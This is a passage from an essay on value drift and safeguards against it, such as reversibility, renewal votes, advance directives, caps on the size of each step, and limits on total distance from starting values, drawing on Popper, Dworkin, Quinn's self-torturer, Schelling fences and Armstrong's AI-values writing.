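Draining the marsh now is worth 4. Waiting is worth 1 if the town ignores what it will learn and 5 if it takes that information into account, so the town drains the marsh at once in the first case and waits in the second. The difference between the two values of waiting, 5 − 1 = 4, is the *option value*. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have simply used the averages.

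If X is next year's uncertain benefit, the option value is E[max(X, 0)] − max(E[X], 0), where E is the average over all possibilities. It is never negative, because someone who sees X before choosing can always do what she would have done without seeing it. It doesn't depend on risk aversion. But it is positive only if the chooser learns something by waiting and remains free to act on it.

The same numbers can apply to a change of values. A woman is thinking of joining a strict religious community that will probably change what she cares about. By her present standards, the first year is worth 3, and life there afterwards is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8. If she can never leave, joining is worth 4. If she can leave after a year and resume her old life and values, which count as 0, joining is worth 3 + 5 = 8. The option to leave is therefore worth 4 points. It also lets her take bigger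 risks. If the bad outcome were −20, joining for good would be worth −2 and she would refuse, but joining with the option to leave would still be worth 8.

This is a good argument for preferring reversibility to the vetoes discussed earlier, which often block a change before anyone knows what it is like.

### When the chooser has changed

The calculation assumes that when the woman decides after a year, she will still score the outcomes as she did before she joined. But by then she may think the life she once scored at −8 is a fine one.

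Let *p* be the probability that she wants to leave if things have gone badly by her starting values. Joining is then worth 3 + ½ × 10 + ½ × (1 − *p*) × (−8) = 4 + 4*p*. She is free to leave in every case, but the value of that option, 4*p* points, depends on how likely she is to want to use it. It is worth 4 points if she is certain to want to leave, 1 if there is a one-in-four chance, and nothing if she is certain to stay.

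She might also leave when things have gone well by her starting values. If this happens with probability *r*, she loses 5*r* points on average, so the way back is worth 4*p* − 5*r* points, which can be negative. The proof that having an option never does harm holds only if the chooser's values stay fixed.

How likely she is to want to leave probably also depends on what has gone wrong. Suppose the −8 is the average of two equally likely outcomes, a mild disappointment (−2) that she would notice and escape, and a thorough indoctrination (−14) that she would welcome. The way back then saves her 2 points with probability one quarter, so it is worth only half a point.

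*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* makes the same objection about humanity as a whole. Some people who are unsure whether the future will be good still argue for preventing extinction, because later generations could decide to end civilisation if it was going badly. The essay replies that people living in the worst futures would be very unlikely to have the ability or the motivation to make that choice. It quotes Lukas Gloor, who thinks the option would help mainly in futures that thoughtful altruists already control, where people need it least. Gloor still gives the option some weight, partly because even careful people may have risks left to reduce. A reader added that the argument works best when a person is preserving their own options, though even then they might lose their ideals in the meantime.

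Economists have occasionally allowed for people's preferences changing over time. Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998), in *Uncertain future preferences and conservation*, criticized earlier work on option value for ignoring the possibility that later generations will value nature differently. They might value it more because they understand it better, or less because they are happy living in a more artificial world. In the paper's model, a planner decides how fast to use up a fixed resource, knowing that at some unknown date people's enjoyment of it may rise or fall by a certain proportion.

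Suppose people are equally likely to end up enjoying the resource 20% more or 20% less, so their average enjoyment is the same as today's. If they care only about consuming the resource, the best plan is the same as if tastes never changed. Uncertainty about tastes alters this plan only when the planner expects them to move in one direction. If people also value the stock itself, as with a forest or a landscape, uncertainty can justify conserving either more or less.

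Beltratti and colleagues count each generation's enjoyment by that generation's own tastes, so they don't treat it as a loss in itself when a generation stops caring about forests. That may be the right way to plan oil use, but someone worried about value drift would object that this change in caring is what they wanted to guard against.

### Who decides at renewal

One possible repair is to make every change lapse unless people renew it, so that the old arrangement returns if nobody acts. This could stop changes from surviving only through inertia. But only a definite change can be given an expiry date, and people often lose values, such as honouring ancestors, without deciding to. Convictions are also harder to cancel than laws. When a law lapses, courts stop enforcing it, but people who have come to believe in it will go on believing in it.

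The people who decide whether to renew a change already hold the new values, so the further they have drifted, the more likely they are to renew it. In the two-value example, the person at (54,47) doesn't mind whether the step lapses, because her old values are still within the 5 points she accepts. At (90,20), returning to (50,50) would take her 50 points from the values she now wants, so she renews without hesitation.

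Early renewals are therefore more informative than late ones. Two years after a change in the law, most voters formed their views before the change, while after sixty years hardly any did. An early vote does have the opposite bias, though, since people may reject something good merely because they aren't used to it.

A stricter version would let the change lapse before asking about renewal, so that the person decides with her old values restored and some memory of the new ones. How much this helps depends on how far back she goes. If only the latest step lapses, she will approve it again, as she did before. If all ten steps lapse together, she returns to (50,50), judges (90,20) by her starting values, and refuses it.

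A stored record of the old values can at least reveal drift that nobody has noticed. The volunteers who defended the reverse of their own survey answers would have been much harder to fool if they could have checked an unaltered copy. But whoever reads the record will use her current values to decide what to do about it. Modern readers can learn in some detail what the Spartans admired without wanting to live that way. A record that includes the reasons behind the old values might be more effective, but only if the reader still shares enough of those values to find the reasons persuasive, so it is likely to work best after small changes.

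The remaining repair gives an outside party the power to restore the old values. Parfit's young Russian gave his wife this role, so the result depends on her values. If they drift along with his, she offers no protection, and neither does a court whose judges grow up in the society they are supposed to restrain. If her values stay fixed, she can impose them on people who have all changed theirs for good reasons, as entrenched constitutional clauses can. She may also have interests of her own, so he has to trust her to enforce his old ideals and not her own preferences.

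### Advance directives in dementia

In medicine, people can already bind their later selves through advance directives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, the orthodox legal view is that once a patient can no longer decide, doctors should follow her directive if she left one. If she didn't, they should try to work out what she would have chosen. If they can't, they should consider what is generally in a patient's best interests.

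The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended the authority of the earlier self. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) argued that we let people make decisions that are bad for them because autonomy lets them shape their lives as a whole according to their own values. On that view, a competent person may settle in advance how her life should end, even if she is no longer competent when the time comes. Dworkin preferred this to the explanation that people usually know their own interests best, which doesn't account for why we let smokers smoke when they themselves think they would be better off stopping. That explanation would also give advance directives little weight, because people are poor judges of what would be good for them in circumstances they have never experienced.

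He tested this on a Jehovah's Witness whose faith forbids blood transfusions, and who signs a document refusing them even if he later begs for one:

- In one version, the man is dying and competent, and he pleads for a transfusion because he finds that he wants to live. Dworkin would give it to him, even if everyone was confident that he would be appalled the next day.
- In another, the accident that made the transfusion necessary has also deranged him, and he demands it in that state. If he would recover his reason and be appalled, Dworkin thinks that giving him the transfusion would violate his autonomy.

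The man would regret the transfusion in both versions, so regret can't explain the different verdicts. Dworkin argues that they differ because only the competent man can cancel his earlier decision. Dworkin concludes that a past decision should govern a patient's care even against her present wishes, unless she changed her mind while she was still competent.

The conclusion is harsh when the patient is content. Dworkin later considered Margo, a real patient with Alzheimer's disease who seemed very happy, and imagined that she had once signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness she might develop. He relied on a distinction, described in *The problem of value change*, between people's *experiential interests* in having pleasant days and their *critical interests* in the success of their lives overall, and he held that the critical interests matter more. In 1986 he had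 admitted that we might be unable to refuse a patient who pleads for her life, but he insisted that giving in would not respect her autonomy.

Rebecca Dresser, a professor of law and medical ethics, disagreed. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argued that doctors should sometimes disregard directives that would hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. *Advance directives as a tool to respect patients' values and preferences* summarises her reasoning that dignity and privacy may mean a great deal to a healthy adult and nothing to a patient with severe dementia, who can still suffer serious harm if doctors follow wishes based on those values. In a lecture covered in the University of Virginia School of Law's report *Complete Autonomy Not the Solution for Dementia Patients*, she also questioned how people could imagine what they would want once they no longer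 had their present concerns.

Dresser's doubt about foresight applies to anyone who tries to bind a later self, with or without dementia. Dworkin's argument gives little help against drift because of his proviso about competence. The Russian was competent when he changed his mind in middle age. As far as his own autonomy is concerned, he resembles the Witness who finds that he wants to live, and his new decision should stand. The peasants' claim to the land is a separate matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska thinks that patients in the middle stages of Alzheimer's can keep genuine values, such as attachment to their families, even when they are too confused to act on them, and that these values should guide their care. If she is right, a later self needs even less to overrule an earlier one than Dworkin requires.

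Dworkin does suggest that a patient's choices may show that she has lost the relevant capacity if they contradict one another, and "perhaps even" if they break radically with the values of her previous life. Applying that second test outside dementia would be dangerous, because a family could treat every religious conversion as a symptom, and a society could treat its reformers' views the same way. Dworkin also requires an actual past decision that considered the patient's present circumstances. Few people worried about drift could supply one, because they would have to anticipate the specific change, as Armstrong 1 would have had to anticipate becoming too fond of rocks.

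### Directives for a crisis that passes

People with bipolar disorder have episodes of severe illness and usually recover between them. Some would like to write a *self-binding directive*, in which they consent in advance to involuntary admission or treatment during a future crisis. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that people can't revoke such a directive in the circumstances they wrote it for.

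In October 2017 the charity Bipolar UK emailed a survey to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed answers from 932 people who reported a professional diagnosis. The question was whether it was a good idea for a person to require others to respect her care plan even if she no longer agreed with it during an episode. 719 (77%) said definitely or probably yes, 120 (13%) were neutral and 90 (10%) said no.

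The researchers also studied the reasons 565 of these people gave. Among them, 463 (82%) favoured the idea, and 411 of those said illness distorts their thinking. Some described becoming a different person when ill. Of the 65 who rejected the idea, 26 thought their decisions when unwell could still be valid. One said that mania made them happy and productive and moved their life forward, and that no psychiatrist would believe this.

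These percentages may not hold for everyone with the disorder. Only 5.61% of the mailing list completed the survey, a figure that includes carers, and the question began with the claim that some people think such statements are a good idea. Still, the survey shows that many people with direct experience of severe illness would choose to bind themselves.

Their reasons don't apply easily to drift. The people in favour wanted a well self, which they expected to return, to overrule an ill one. Most respondents seemed to assume that doctors would use the directive only once the person had lost the capacity to decide. A common worry was that the person would change her mind while well and not update the plan. So they wanted to remain free to change their minds while well, which is when drift happens. Ordinary drift also has no recovery after which the person could say which self was right.

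Laws on self-binding directives vary by country. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a 2022 paper about Germany, reported that Dutch law explicitly provided for them. German law made ordinary advance directives binding in both physical and mental healthcare but had no explicit provision for self-binding ones. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities supports advance planning but, as Gergel and colleagues point out, it also wants to abolish involuntary treatment, which would leave a self-binding directive with nothing to authorise.

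### Good changes stay open too

A rule that keeps every change reversible also keeps good changes reversible. Abolishing slavery was moral progress by the standard that nobody may own another person. Suppose a country abolishes slavery under a rule that every such law lapses after ten years unless voters renew it, and each renewal has a 95% chance of passing. The chance that abolition survives twenty renewals is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In a real case, France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, restored it under Napoleon in 1802 and abolished it again only in 1848.

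The early votes are the best test of a bad change because many voters still hold the old values, but they would also be the most dangerous. After abolition, those voters would include former slaveholders who want their property back, and the freed people might not have a vote at all. Restoring a set of values also doesn't undo what people did after abandoning it. Even if a later government abolished slavery again, it couldn't give back the years people had spent enslaved.

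According to the theory of option value, keeping a decision reversible is worth nothing if no possible discovery would change it. People who are sure they could never learn anything that would justify slavery lose nothing by making its abolition permanent, and they protect it from a bad vote. But people whose values had gone bad through a series of changes would be just as sure of them, and would have the same reason to make them permanent. A rule that makes abolition permanent but leaves other changes reversible therefore needs someone to judge which changes are good enough to lock in, and a purely procedural safeguard can't supply that judgment.

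## Limiting the size and number of steps

Step limits may cap the size, number or pace of changes. They are meant to ensure that each decision is made while the change is still small, because that is when people are most willing to undo it.

### The case for small steps

The best-known defence of small steps comes from politics. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper contrasted utopian reformers, who plan a whole society and rebuild everything to fit, with piecemeal reformers. A piecemeal reformer picks an urgent evil, changes one institution, such as unemployment insurance, and compares the results with what she expected. If the reform fails, the damage is limited and people can repair it. When everything changes at once, people can't tell which change caused which result, so they learn little from the failure.

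Popper also argued that rebuilding a society takes so long that values may change along the way. The people who finish the work may not share the ideals of those who planned it, and the steps already taken may lead away from what they now want. He treated this as a reason not to commit to a distant goal. Avoiding that commitment protects a society from pursuing an outdated plan, but it does not limit the change in values.

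The political scientist Charles Lindblom made a similar case in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). Officials compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, and rarely rank all their values before looking for the policy that best serves them. An official choosing between two similar budgets only has to decide whether a little more of one good thing is worth a little less of another, and she doesn't have to forecast the effects of an untried policy. Lindblom's test of a good policy was that people with different aims could agree on it.

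Small steps offer a similar advantage to someone changing her values, since a mistake does little harm if she notices it. But Popper's reformer can measure unemployment the same way before and after a reform, whereas someone at (54,47) judges the step there by the values she holds after taking it. She may therefore miss a mistake and take her next step from there.

Critics later called Lindblom's method too conservative. In *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979), he replied that a quick succession of small changes can transform a society faster than an occasional large one. This is a good answer, but it also means that small steps alone don't keep anyone close to where they started.

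### Small decisions that add up

The economist Alfred Kahn named the problem in *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966). He got the idea when Ithaca, New York, lost its passenger railway. Travellers had used cars, buses and planes when it suited them and relied on the train in bad weather. Each choice was sensible, but together they left the railway with too little income to continue, and nobody had asked the travellers whether they wanted to lose it.

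Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) reprints Kahn's general version of the argument. If a hundred consumers each choose *x*, the market may produce *X* (100*x*), even though they might have voted against *X* if asked. The consumer can then be "victimized by the narrowness of the contexts in which he exercises his sovereignty."

The person at (50,50) is in the same position, and in one way a step limit makes it worse. She would refuse a move to (90,20) if someone openly proposed it, but under the limit nobody is allowed to propose the whole move, so she never gets to refuse it.

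Kahn's travellers could complain about losing the train because their preferences had stayed the same and they still wanted it. Someone whose values have drifted to (90,20) doesn't miss what she gave up, so she has no reason to complain.

The teaching site Living Economics, summarizing Kahn's essay, concludes that people need to see the large alternatives as a package, for example more spending on roads and air travel or more on railways. It adds that governments could offer voters such choices but often don't, because of special interests or a lack of foresight. For values, the equivalent would be to ask about the endpoint, which a step limit doesn't do.

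### What a cap on size adds up to

If each step may be at most 5 points long, *n* steps can take a person up to 5*n* points from her start, so only the ends of the scales limit the total distance. Lowering the cap to 1 point makes her take fifty steps to reach (90,20) instead of ten. She can still reach either (90,20) or (10,80), so the result depends on the route as much as before.

A lower cap on step size slows random drift more than drift in one direction. Random steps partly cancel, so drifting 50 points typically takes 100 steps of 5 points each but 2,500 steps of 1 point each, which is twenty-five times as many. If every step goes in the same direction, the same cut in the cap multiplies the number of steps by only five. A low cap therefore protects well against random change, as long as people don't take more steps to compensate, but it protects much less against a patient manipulator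 or a chain of arguments that all push the same way.

### Allowances that shrink

A cap can limit the total if it shrinks. Suppose the first step may be *L* points long, and each later step may be at most a fraction *r* of the one before. The most a person can ever travel is

*L* + *Lr* + *Lr*² + … = *L*/(1 − *r*).

With a first step of 5 points, the greatest distances are:

| Size of each step | After 3 steps | After 10 steps | Upper limit |
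|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the last | 15 | 50 | None |
| 10% smaller than the last | 13.6 | 32.6 | 50 |
| 25% smaller than the last | 11.6 | 18.9 | 20 |

Shrinking the steps limits the total drift only if they shrink fast enough. If the second step may be half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter as long and so on, the total can still grow beyond any limit, although it takes more than 12,000 steps to reach 50 points.

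A shrinking allowance therefore also limits the total distance. Anyone who chooses a first step of 5 points and reduces each later step by 25% has set that limit at 20 points, perhaps without noticing. She could still end up near (66,38) or near (34,62), depending on which way she went first.

The disguised limit is also stricter than an open one, because it counts total distance travelled, not distance from the start. A person who takes a step of 5 points and then goes back 3.75 has used 8.75 of her 20 points, though she is only 1.25 points from where she began. If she instead takes three full steps in one direction, she is 11.6 points away with 8.4 points left, so she can never return to (50,50). Unless the rule exempted steps back, it would prevent her from recovering the starting values it was meant to protect.

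The early steps also matter far more than the late ones. If each step is 25% smaller than the last, the first uses a quarter of all the change she can ever make, and the first three use more than half. Suppose all three move her towards tradition, and the experience convinces her they were a mistake. Popper wanted small steps so that people could learn from them, but she now has little room to act on what she learned.

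A defender could answer that her earliest selves should make the largest changes because they are closest to her starting values. That is reasonable if the main danger is corruption, since the later selves may already be corrupt, but it's a poor arrangement if the main danger is ignorance.

Shrinking step limits also discourage caution, because they give her a reason to make her first step as large as she can. If each step must be 25% smaller than the last one she actually took, a careful first step of 1 point leaves her only 3 more points for the rest of her life. If the limit shrinks on a fixed schedule instead, she loses whatever allowance she doesn't use.

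### Capping the number and the pace

A reader of Armstrong's seven-step chain proposed capping the number of steps. The reader first considered a system that would refuse any change whose eventual results a person finds objectionable now, but worried that a racist would then never accept a non-racist version of himself. As a compromise, the reader suggested allowing only "two or three" links between a person and the extrapolated values that a machine would act on. That would leave some room for growth but, the reader hoped, not enough to end up with horrifying values.

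With a limit of three links, Armstrong 1 would end up as Armstrong 4, who cares equally about all sentient creatures. Armstrong 4 would like to extend his concern to everything alive, but he has no links left. Many people would find his values demanding, but he isn't planning to end all life for the sake of rocks.

A limit on the number of steps does little without a limit on their size. Someone could describe the entire chain of changes as one reform called "extending moral concern", just as a legislature can put fifty changes into one bill. If each step is limited to 5 points, three steps can cover at most 15 points, so the two limits together are again a limit on distance.

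The proposal would also let the extrapolated self approve a higher or lower number of links later. Armstrong 4 wants to go on, so he would probably ask for three more links, which would take the chain to Armstrong 7. The cap therefore works only if the people it has stopped can't raise it.

A cap on pace allows any number of steps but requires a wait between them. At one 5-point step a year, reaching (90,20) takes ten years, and the cap doesn't prevent an eleventh step. The wait can still help. A wait after a step gives people time to see its results before they take another, and a wait before a step makes them approve the same change twice, which filters out approvals given in a passing mood. Suppose a bad idea appeals to someone on one day in five and a good one on nine days in ten. If she must approve on two days far enough apart for her moods to be unrelated, the bad idea passes 4% of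 the time and the good one 81%. Requiring a second approval doesn't help when approval is steady, as with the person at (50,50), who will approve of (54,47) just as readily next year.

A slow pace can make drift harder to notice. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described how each generation of his colleagues took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal, and so underestimated the total decline. Similarly, if a society changes its values by one step per generation, there may eventually be nobody alive who remembers the original values.

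### Whether the judge keeps the same standard

People in laboratory experiments change their standards within a single session, while Pauly's colleagues took decades. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven experiments with Harvard students. In the first, students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. For some students, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the others, that share fell in stages to 6%, and as blue dots became rare, these students began to call some dots blue that they had earlier said were not.

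The seventh experiment tested moral judgments by having 84 students act as reviewers on a research ethics board and approve or reject 240 short proposals. The researchers had used other people's ratings to classify the proposals as ethical, ambiguous or unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that would make them itch and tell them it was a remedy for itching. For half the students, a third of the proposals were unethical throughout. For the other half, the unethical share was a third for the first 96 proposals and then fell in stages to about 4% for the last 72. This second group became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, while the first group judged them much as before.

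A society that reduces cruelty step by step might respond in the same way. As the worst cases disappeared, its members would start to condemn things they used to let pass, and each new reform would seem as urgent as the last. Levari and colleagues take no position on whether such expansions are good. The stricter reviewers better upheld the standard that researchers shouldn't deceive volunteers, but they were less fair, because they judged late proposals more harshly than similar early ones.

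The shift persisted when the researchers told students that blue dots would become less common, when they asked students to judge consistently, and when they also offered $10 to each of the five most consistent students. It was about the same size whether the blue dots became rare gradually or all at once. That comparison involved only 37 students and concerned colours, but if the result holds for values, making each change smaller won't keep the judge's standard steady.

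When blue dots became more common, the effect reversed and students called fewer dots blue. People might similarly excuse more misconduct as they see more of it, but the researchers didn't test this with the proposals.

Other researchers have replicated the colour effect, including in two experiments in *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* (2025). The shift is smaller in older adults than in younger ones, for both colours and ethical decisions. Albrecht and Spektor (2025) review later work in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*. They point out that the shift seems to occur in judgments of women's body size but not men's, so it may depend on what people have learned from their culture. They also say it is unclear whether the shift lasts or depends only on what people have just seen. If it fades within hours, it is weak evidence about drift over decades.

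Albrecht and Spektor describe later experiments by Levari in which the shift shrank or disappeared when the range of the rarer category grew at the same time. Reviewers of small steps might therefore keep a steadier standard if they regularly revisited extreme past cases, although it is a guess that the finding applies to moral judgments over many years.

It would be unwise to rely on a better-known study, Gino and Bazerman (2009), which reported that people are less aware of other people's ethical lapses when standards slip gradually than when they change abruptly. In February 2025, Bazerman said on Many Co-Authors, a site about the data behind papers written with Gino, that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, that it had not confirmed the original results, and that he no longer stood by the paper's claims.

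Evidence is mixed on whether gradual steps make people's own misconduct more likely. Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, in *The slippery slope*, found that gradually increasing indiscretions can make people behave less ethically. But across four experiments, *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017) found that participants were more likely to engage in severe corruption when they could do so immediately than when minor forms came first. If large temptations are more dangerous when they come suddenly, a cap on step size has some value even though it doesn't limit the total change. However, these experiments measured behavior rather than values, and someone can take a bribe while still believing bribery is wrong.

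### Changes that don't divide

Some moral progress comes as one large change. If people could make that change in pieces, a step cap would only delay it, but victims would keep suffering in the meantime. Suppose that ending a cruel practice requires a change of 50 points, that the cap allows 5 points a year, and that each step reduces the cruelty by a tenth of its original level. Even if the first step comes at once, the victims suffer the equivalent of four and a half years of the practice at full strength before it ends.

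Other changes don't work in pieces. In a society where families avenge their own dead, giving up vengeance and accepting the verdicts of a court would be progress by the standard that fewer people should die violently. But if families give up vengeance first, nothing protects them from their enemies. If they set up the court first and continue to admire vengeance, they will ignore its verdicts. People might reasonably reject either step on its own, even if they would welcome the complete change.

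Suppose someone rates her present values at 0, a set of values at a distance of 10 points at +6, and the values halfway between them at −4. Without a cap on step size, she makes the change in one step. With a cap of 5 points per step, she would have to stop halfway, so she refuses to start. If she also had to wait a year between steps, she would spend that year with the halfway values, and by the end of it she might have lost her reasons for completing the change.

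The cap could include an exemption that lets her approve both halves together as a plan. She would then be judging a change of 10 points, and the same exemption would let someone else approve a ten-step plan to reach (90,20). But she would at least know where the plan ended when she approved it, which she doesn't when she judges each step alone.

Popper's argument for piecemeal reform doesn't require a cap on the size of each change. He didn't confine such reform to small problems, and his main concern was that people should be able to trace results to their causes. That may be easier after a single large change with clear effects, such as replacing feuds with courts, than after twenty small ones whose effects overlap.

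## Limiting total distance from the starting values

A distance limit lets people change their values as quickly and as often as they like, provided they stay within a fixed distance of where they started. Armstrong wrote that if he could fully design his own values, he would allow some slack and moral progress but stop them from wandering too far from their starting point. His earlier *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* lists four general ways to keep value change from going wrong: staying near the starting point, reducing errors along the way, settling most of the right values in advance, and learning what bad endpoints look like in order to avoid them.

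His main argument, in *Values determined by “stopping” properties*, is that even mild pressure can carry reflection a very long way, because reflection ends wherever people no longer want to change. He illustrates this with a game in which two players keep undercutting each other. In a simple version, both start at 100 and take turns lowering their numbers for as long as they like. Each then receives the lower number in euros, and if the numbers differ, the player with the lower one gets 2 euros extra. The first player drops to 99 and stands to get 101 euros. The second then drops to 98 and stands to get 100 euros instead of 99. Each move gains the player who makes it one euro, but the game ends with one player receiving 2 euros and the other nothing.

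If the rules forbade any number below 80, two equally greedy and short-sighted players would finish with 82 and 80 euros. The limit helps them without making either wiser, and a distance limit for values is attractive for the same reason. To apply one, people need a baseline, a way to measure distance from it, and a maximum allowed distance.

### How a fixed line stops a chain

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander (2012) imagines that someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that lowers his reluctance to murder by 1%. Gandhi accepts, because he could give the money to charity and would still be a pacifist for all practical purposes. Then he gets the same offer again. Suppose he decides that he can safely take five pills, because at 95% of his original reluctance he would still be certain to act as a pacifist. After the fifth pill, the 95% Gandhi decides whether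 to take more, and he thinks 90% would be fine. If every Gandhi is comfortable with becoming five points less reluctant, he will keep taking pills until he is killing people.

Gandhi could refuse the first pill, but that means turning down a million dollars to avoid a change that hardly anyone would notice. Alexander suggests that he build a *Schelling fence*. A Schelling point is an arbitrary point that takes on special value as a dividing line, and it becomes a fence when people credibly commit in advance to defending it. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills. If he doesn't trust his own oath, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who will destroy them if Gandhi takes a sixth. He then collects $5 million and stops. The 95% Gandhi would love to move the fence to 90%, but his friend would destroy the possessions if he took another pill.

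Step-by-step judgment can't produce this result, because each pill changes the judge. The fence always measures from the original outlook, so in the two-value example it would count (58,44) as 10 points away, even if that seems close to someone whose values are now at (54,47).

A fence also changes what a person thinks she is choosing between. Alexander describes playing a computer game late at night, when ten more minutes always seem worth having. If he has decided beforehand to stop at midnight, playing on means giving up the only limit he was likely to keep, and he would probably play until dawn. He therefore weighs stopping against playing until dawn rather than against ten more minutes.

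In a society, the fence holds only if enough people are willing to defend it. Alexander imagines a country where 49% of people hate religion and the rest belong to 51 small faiths with 1% each. Members of one faith don't mind when the government bans another they have never liked. After three bans, the remaining believers make up 48% of the population and the atheists outnumber them. The faiths would have done better to agree at the start to defend each other's right to exist, even when they disliked each other.

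### Why an arbitrary line can be reasonable

A limit of 20 points is arbitrary, just as five pills is. If 20 is acceptable, 21 can hardly be a disaster. The standard case of this kind comes from Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). A man agrees to wear a device that passes electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he can't feel any difference between neighbouring ones. Once a week he may move the dial up by one setting in return for $10,000, but he may never turn it back. Each week he seems to have a good reason to go on. After 1,000 weeks he would have $10 million and be in such pain that he would gladly return the money to be back at 0. He knows this in advance, because he can try the higher settings before each decision.

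Unlike Gandhi, the self-torturer keeps the same values throughout, so judging one step at a time can lead to a terrible outcome even when the person's values don't change.

According to White (2017), the most common solution is for the self-torturer to adopt a reasonable plan at the outset for when to stop, and then stick to it. This was Quinn's own view. But it doesn't explain why one stopping point is better than its neighbours, or why he shouldn't change the plan when he reaches that point.

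Tenenbaum and Raffman answer in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* that a stopping point need not be better than its neighbours. Many human projects are vague, in that nothing marks the exact moment of success. Someone writing a book must spend enough time on it overall, but no particular afternoon is essential. The project also permits her to put down the newspaper and work on a given afternoon, even though reading one more article would not have harmed the book. The self-torturer has the vague project of living relatively free of pain, which permits him to stop at some point even though the next step, taken alone, would be worth the money. His other project, making enough money, requires him not to stop straight away. He acts rationally if he stops anywhere acceptable for both projects.

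If they are right, defenders of a distance limit only need to show that 20 points lies within a range that leaves room for growth and excludes the worst endpoints, not that it is the correct number.

Critics doubt that vagueness explains the self-torturer's problem. *Do we have Vague Projects? (2016)* argues that people's interest in avoiding pain is graded and not vague, since less pain is always somewhat better. On that view, if the whole series of steps harms the self-torturer more than $10 million benefits him, the average step must also harm him more than it benefits him. At least one step is then a mistake, even though he can't feel which. (This assumes that the harm of the whole series is the sum of the harms of its steps, which Tenenbaum and Raffman would not accept.) Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that their reasoning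 fails for most vague projects and for the self-torturer too. Even if there is an exact best stopping point, he can't find it by comparing neighbouring settings, so he would have to estimate where it is and set his limit there. The dispute therefore affects how he should justify the limit more than whether he should have one.

It matters more whether he has to keep to the limit once he has set it. Suppose he plans to stop at setting 25, but when he gets there he decides one more is worth it and stops at 26. He has more money and feels no different, so Tenenbaum and Raffman see nothing irrational in what he did. The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks he should keep to 25, because if he abandons that plan he has little reason to expect he will keep to any other, and he will regret it when he reaches the end. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a rational person has an excellent reason to stop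 before the end, because the end is unbearable. White considers both accounts incomplete.

Tenenbaum and Raffman's reply is convincing for the self-torturer, who dreads the 1,000 setting as much at 26 as he did at 0. It is much less convincing for Gandhi, who minds the prospect of murder a little less at 94% than he did at 95% and so has a weaker reason to stop. Bratman's fear of sliding to the bottom is realistic for someone whose values are drifting, though it seems exaggerated for someone whose values stay the same.

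Crossing one line doesn't always lead to crossing the next. Alexander notes that parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years without banning unpopular opinions in general. He supposes that tradition has turned the exception into a new line, or that the exception was so obvious that nobody else felt threatened.

### Which starting values to use

Tenenbaum and Raffman also describe an amnesiac self-torturer. At each step he has forgotten the earlier ones, believes his pain comes from an accidental injury, and has no reason to expect another offer. He seems rational each time he accepts the money, but he still ends up in agony. A person or society that has lost track of its starting values is in much the same position, so a distance limit is useless unless people can identify the baseline.

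Armstrong admits that the starting values are not well defined, because people haven't thought carefully about every situation and experience changes what they think. He still thinks some outlooks are clearly further from the start than others. A being that cares only about making paperclips would be very far away, one that cares only about money would be quite far, and recognisable human beings doing recognisably human things would be much closer. If people can only make rough comparisons like these, a distance limit will work well for excluding extremes but won't help much with close cases.

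Someone also has to choose when to measure the starting values. Armstrong would seriously worry about an old person whose values hadn't changed since the age of five, and would pity one whose values hadn't changed since eighteen. He also expects that many pre-adolescents would object to going through adolescence if they had the choice. A baseline from childhood would tie people to values that few adults want, but a later one may already include the drift the rule is supposed to catch.

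In the two-value example, suppose the person was at (42,56) when she was twenty and at (50,50) when she was forty. A limit of 20 points from her values at forty allows her to move as far as (66,38). But (66,38) is 30 points from her values at twenty, so the same limit measured from those values rules it out. She held both sets of values, and neither is obviously the right baseline.

A society also has to decide whose values to use as the baseline. Suppose half the population is at (80,20) and the other half at (20,80). The average is (50,50), which nobody holds, and everyone starts more than 42 points from it. Using the majority's values instead would count the minority's outlook as a deviation. If the people who write the baseline exclude slaves or women, the limit will also protect the values of the people who excluded them, and those with the most to gain from change will have had no say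 in how much to allow.

### Misremembering where one started

Even a well-chosen baseline can fail if people remember it wrongly. In an experiment by the psychologists Goethals and Reckman (1973), described in *Our Secret Attitude Changes*, high-school students gave their opinions on several social issues, including whether busing children to different schools would help racial integration. A couple of weeks later, the students discussed busing in groups that each included someone the researchers had given persuasive arguments against the group's view. Many students changed their minds. When the researchers asked them to recall their original answers, they tended to remember having held their new opinion all along.

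Wolfe and Williams found a similar result more recently in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*. They asked people whether spanking is an effective form of discipline, and in a later session had them read a one-sided text on the subject. The readers then reported their current beliefs and tried to recall their earlier ones. Their recollections were biased towards their current beliefs. Both studies concern single issues over a short time, so they don't show how accurately people remember their values from decades ago, though memory is unlikely to improve with the delay.

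A false memory of this kind makes the baseline follow the person. Suppose that whenever she recalls her starting values, she places them a fraction *m* of the way from where they really were to where she is now. If she is really *d* points from the start, she believes she is only (1 − *m*) × *d* points away. With a limit of 20, she won't stop until *d* reaches 20/(1 − *m*):

| How far memory moves the baseline towards the present | True distance at which she stops |
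|---|---|
| Not at all | 20 |
| A quarter of the way | 26.7 |
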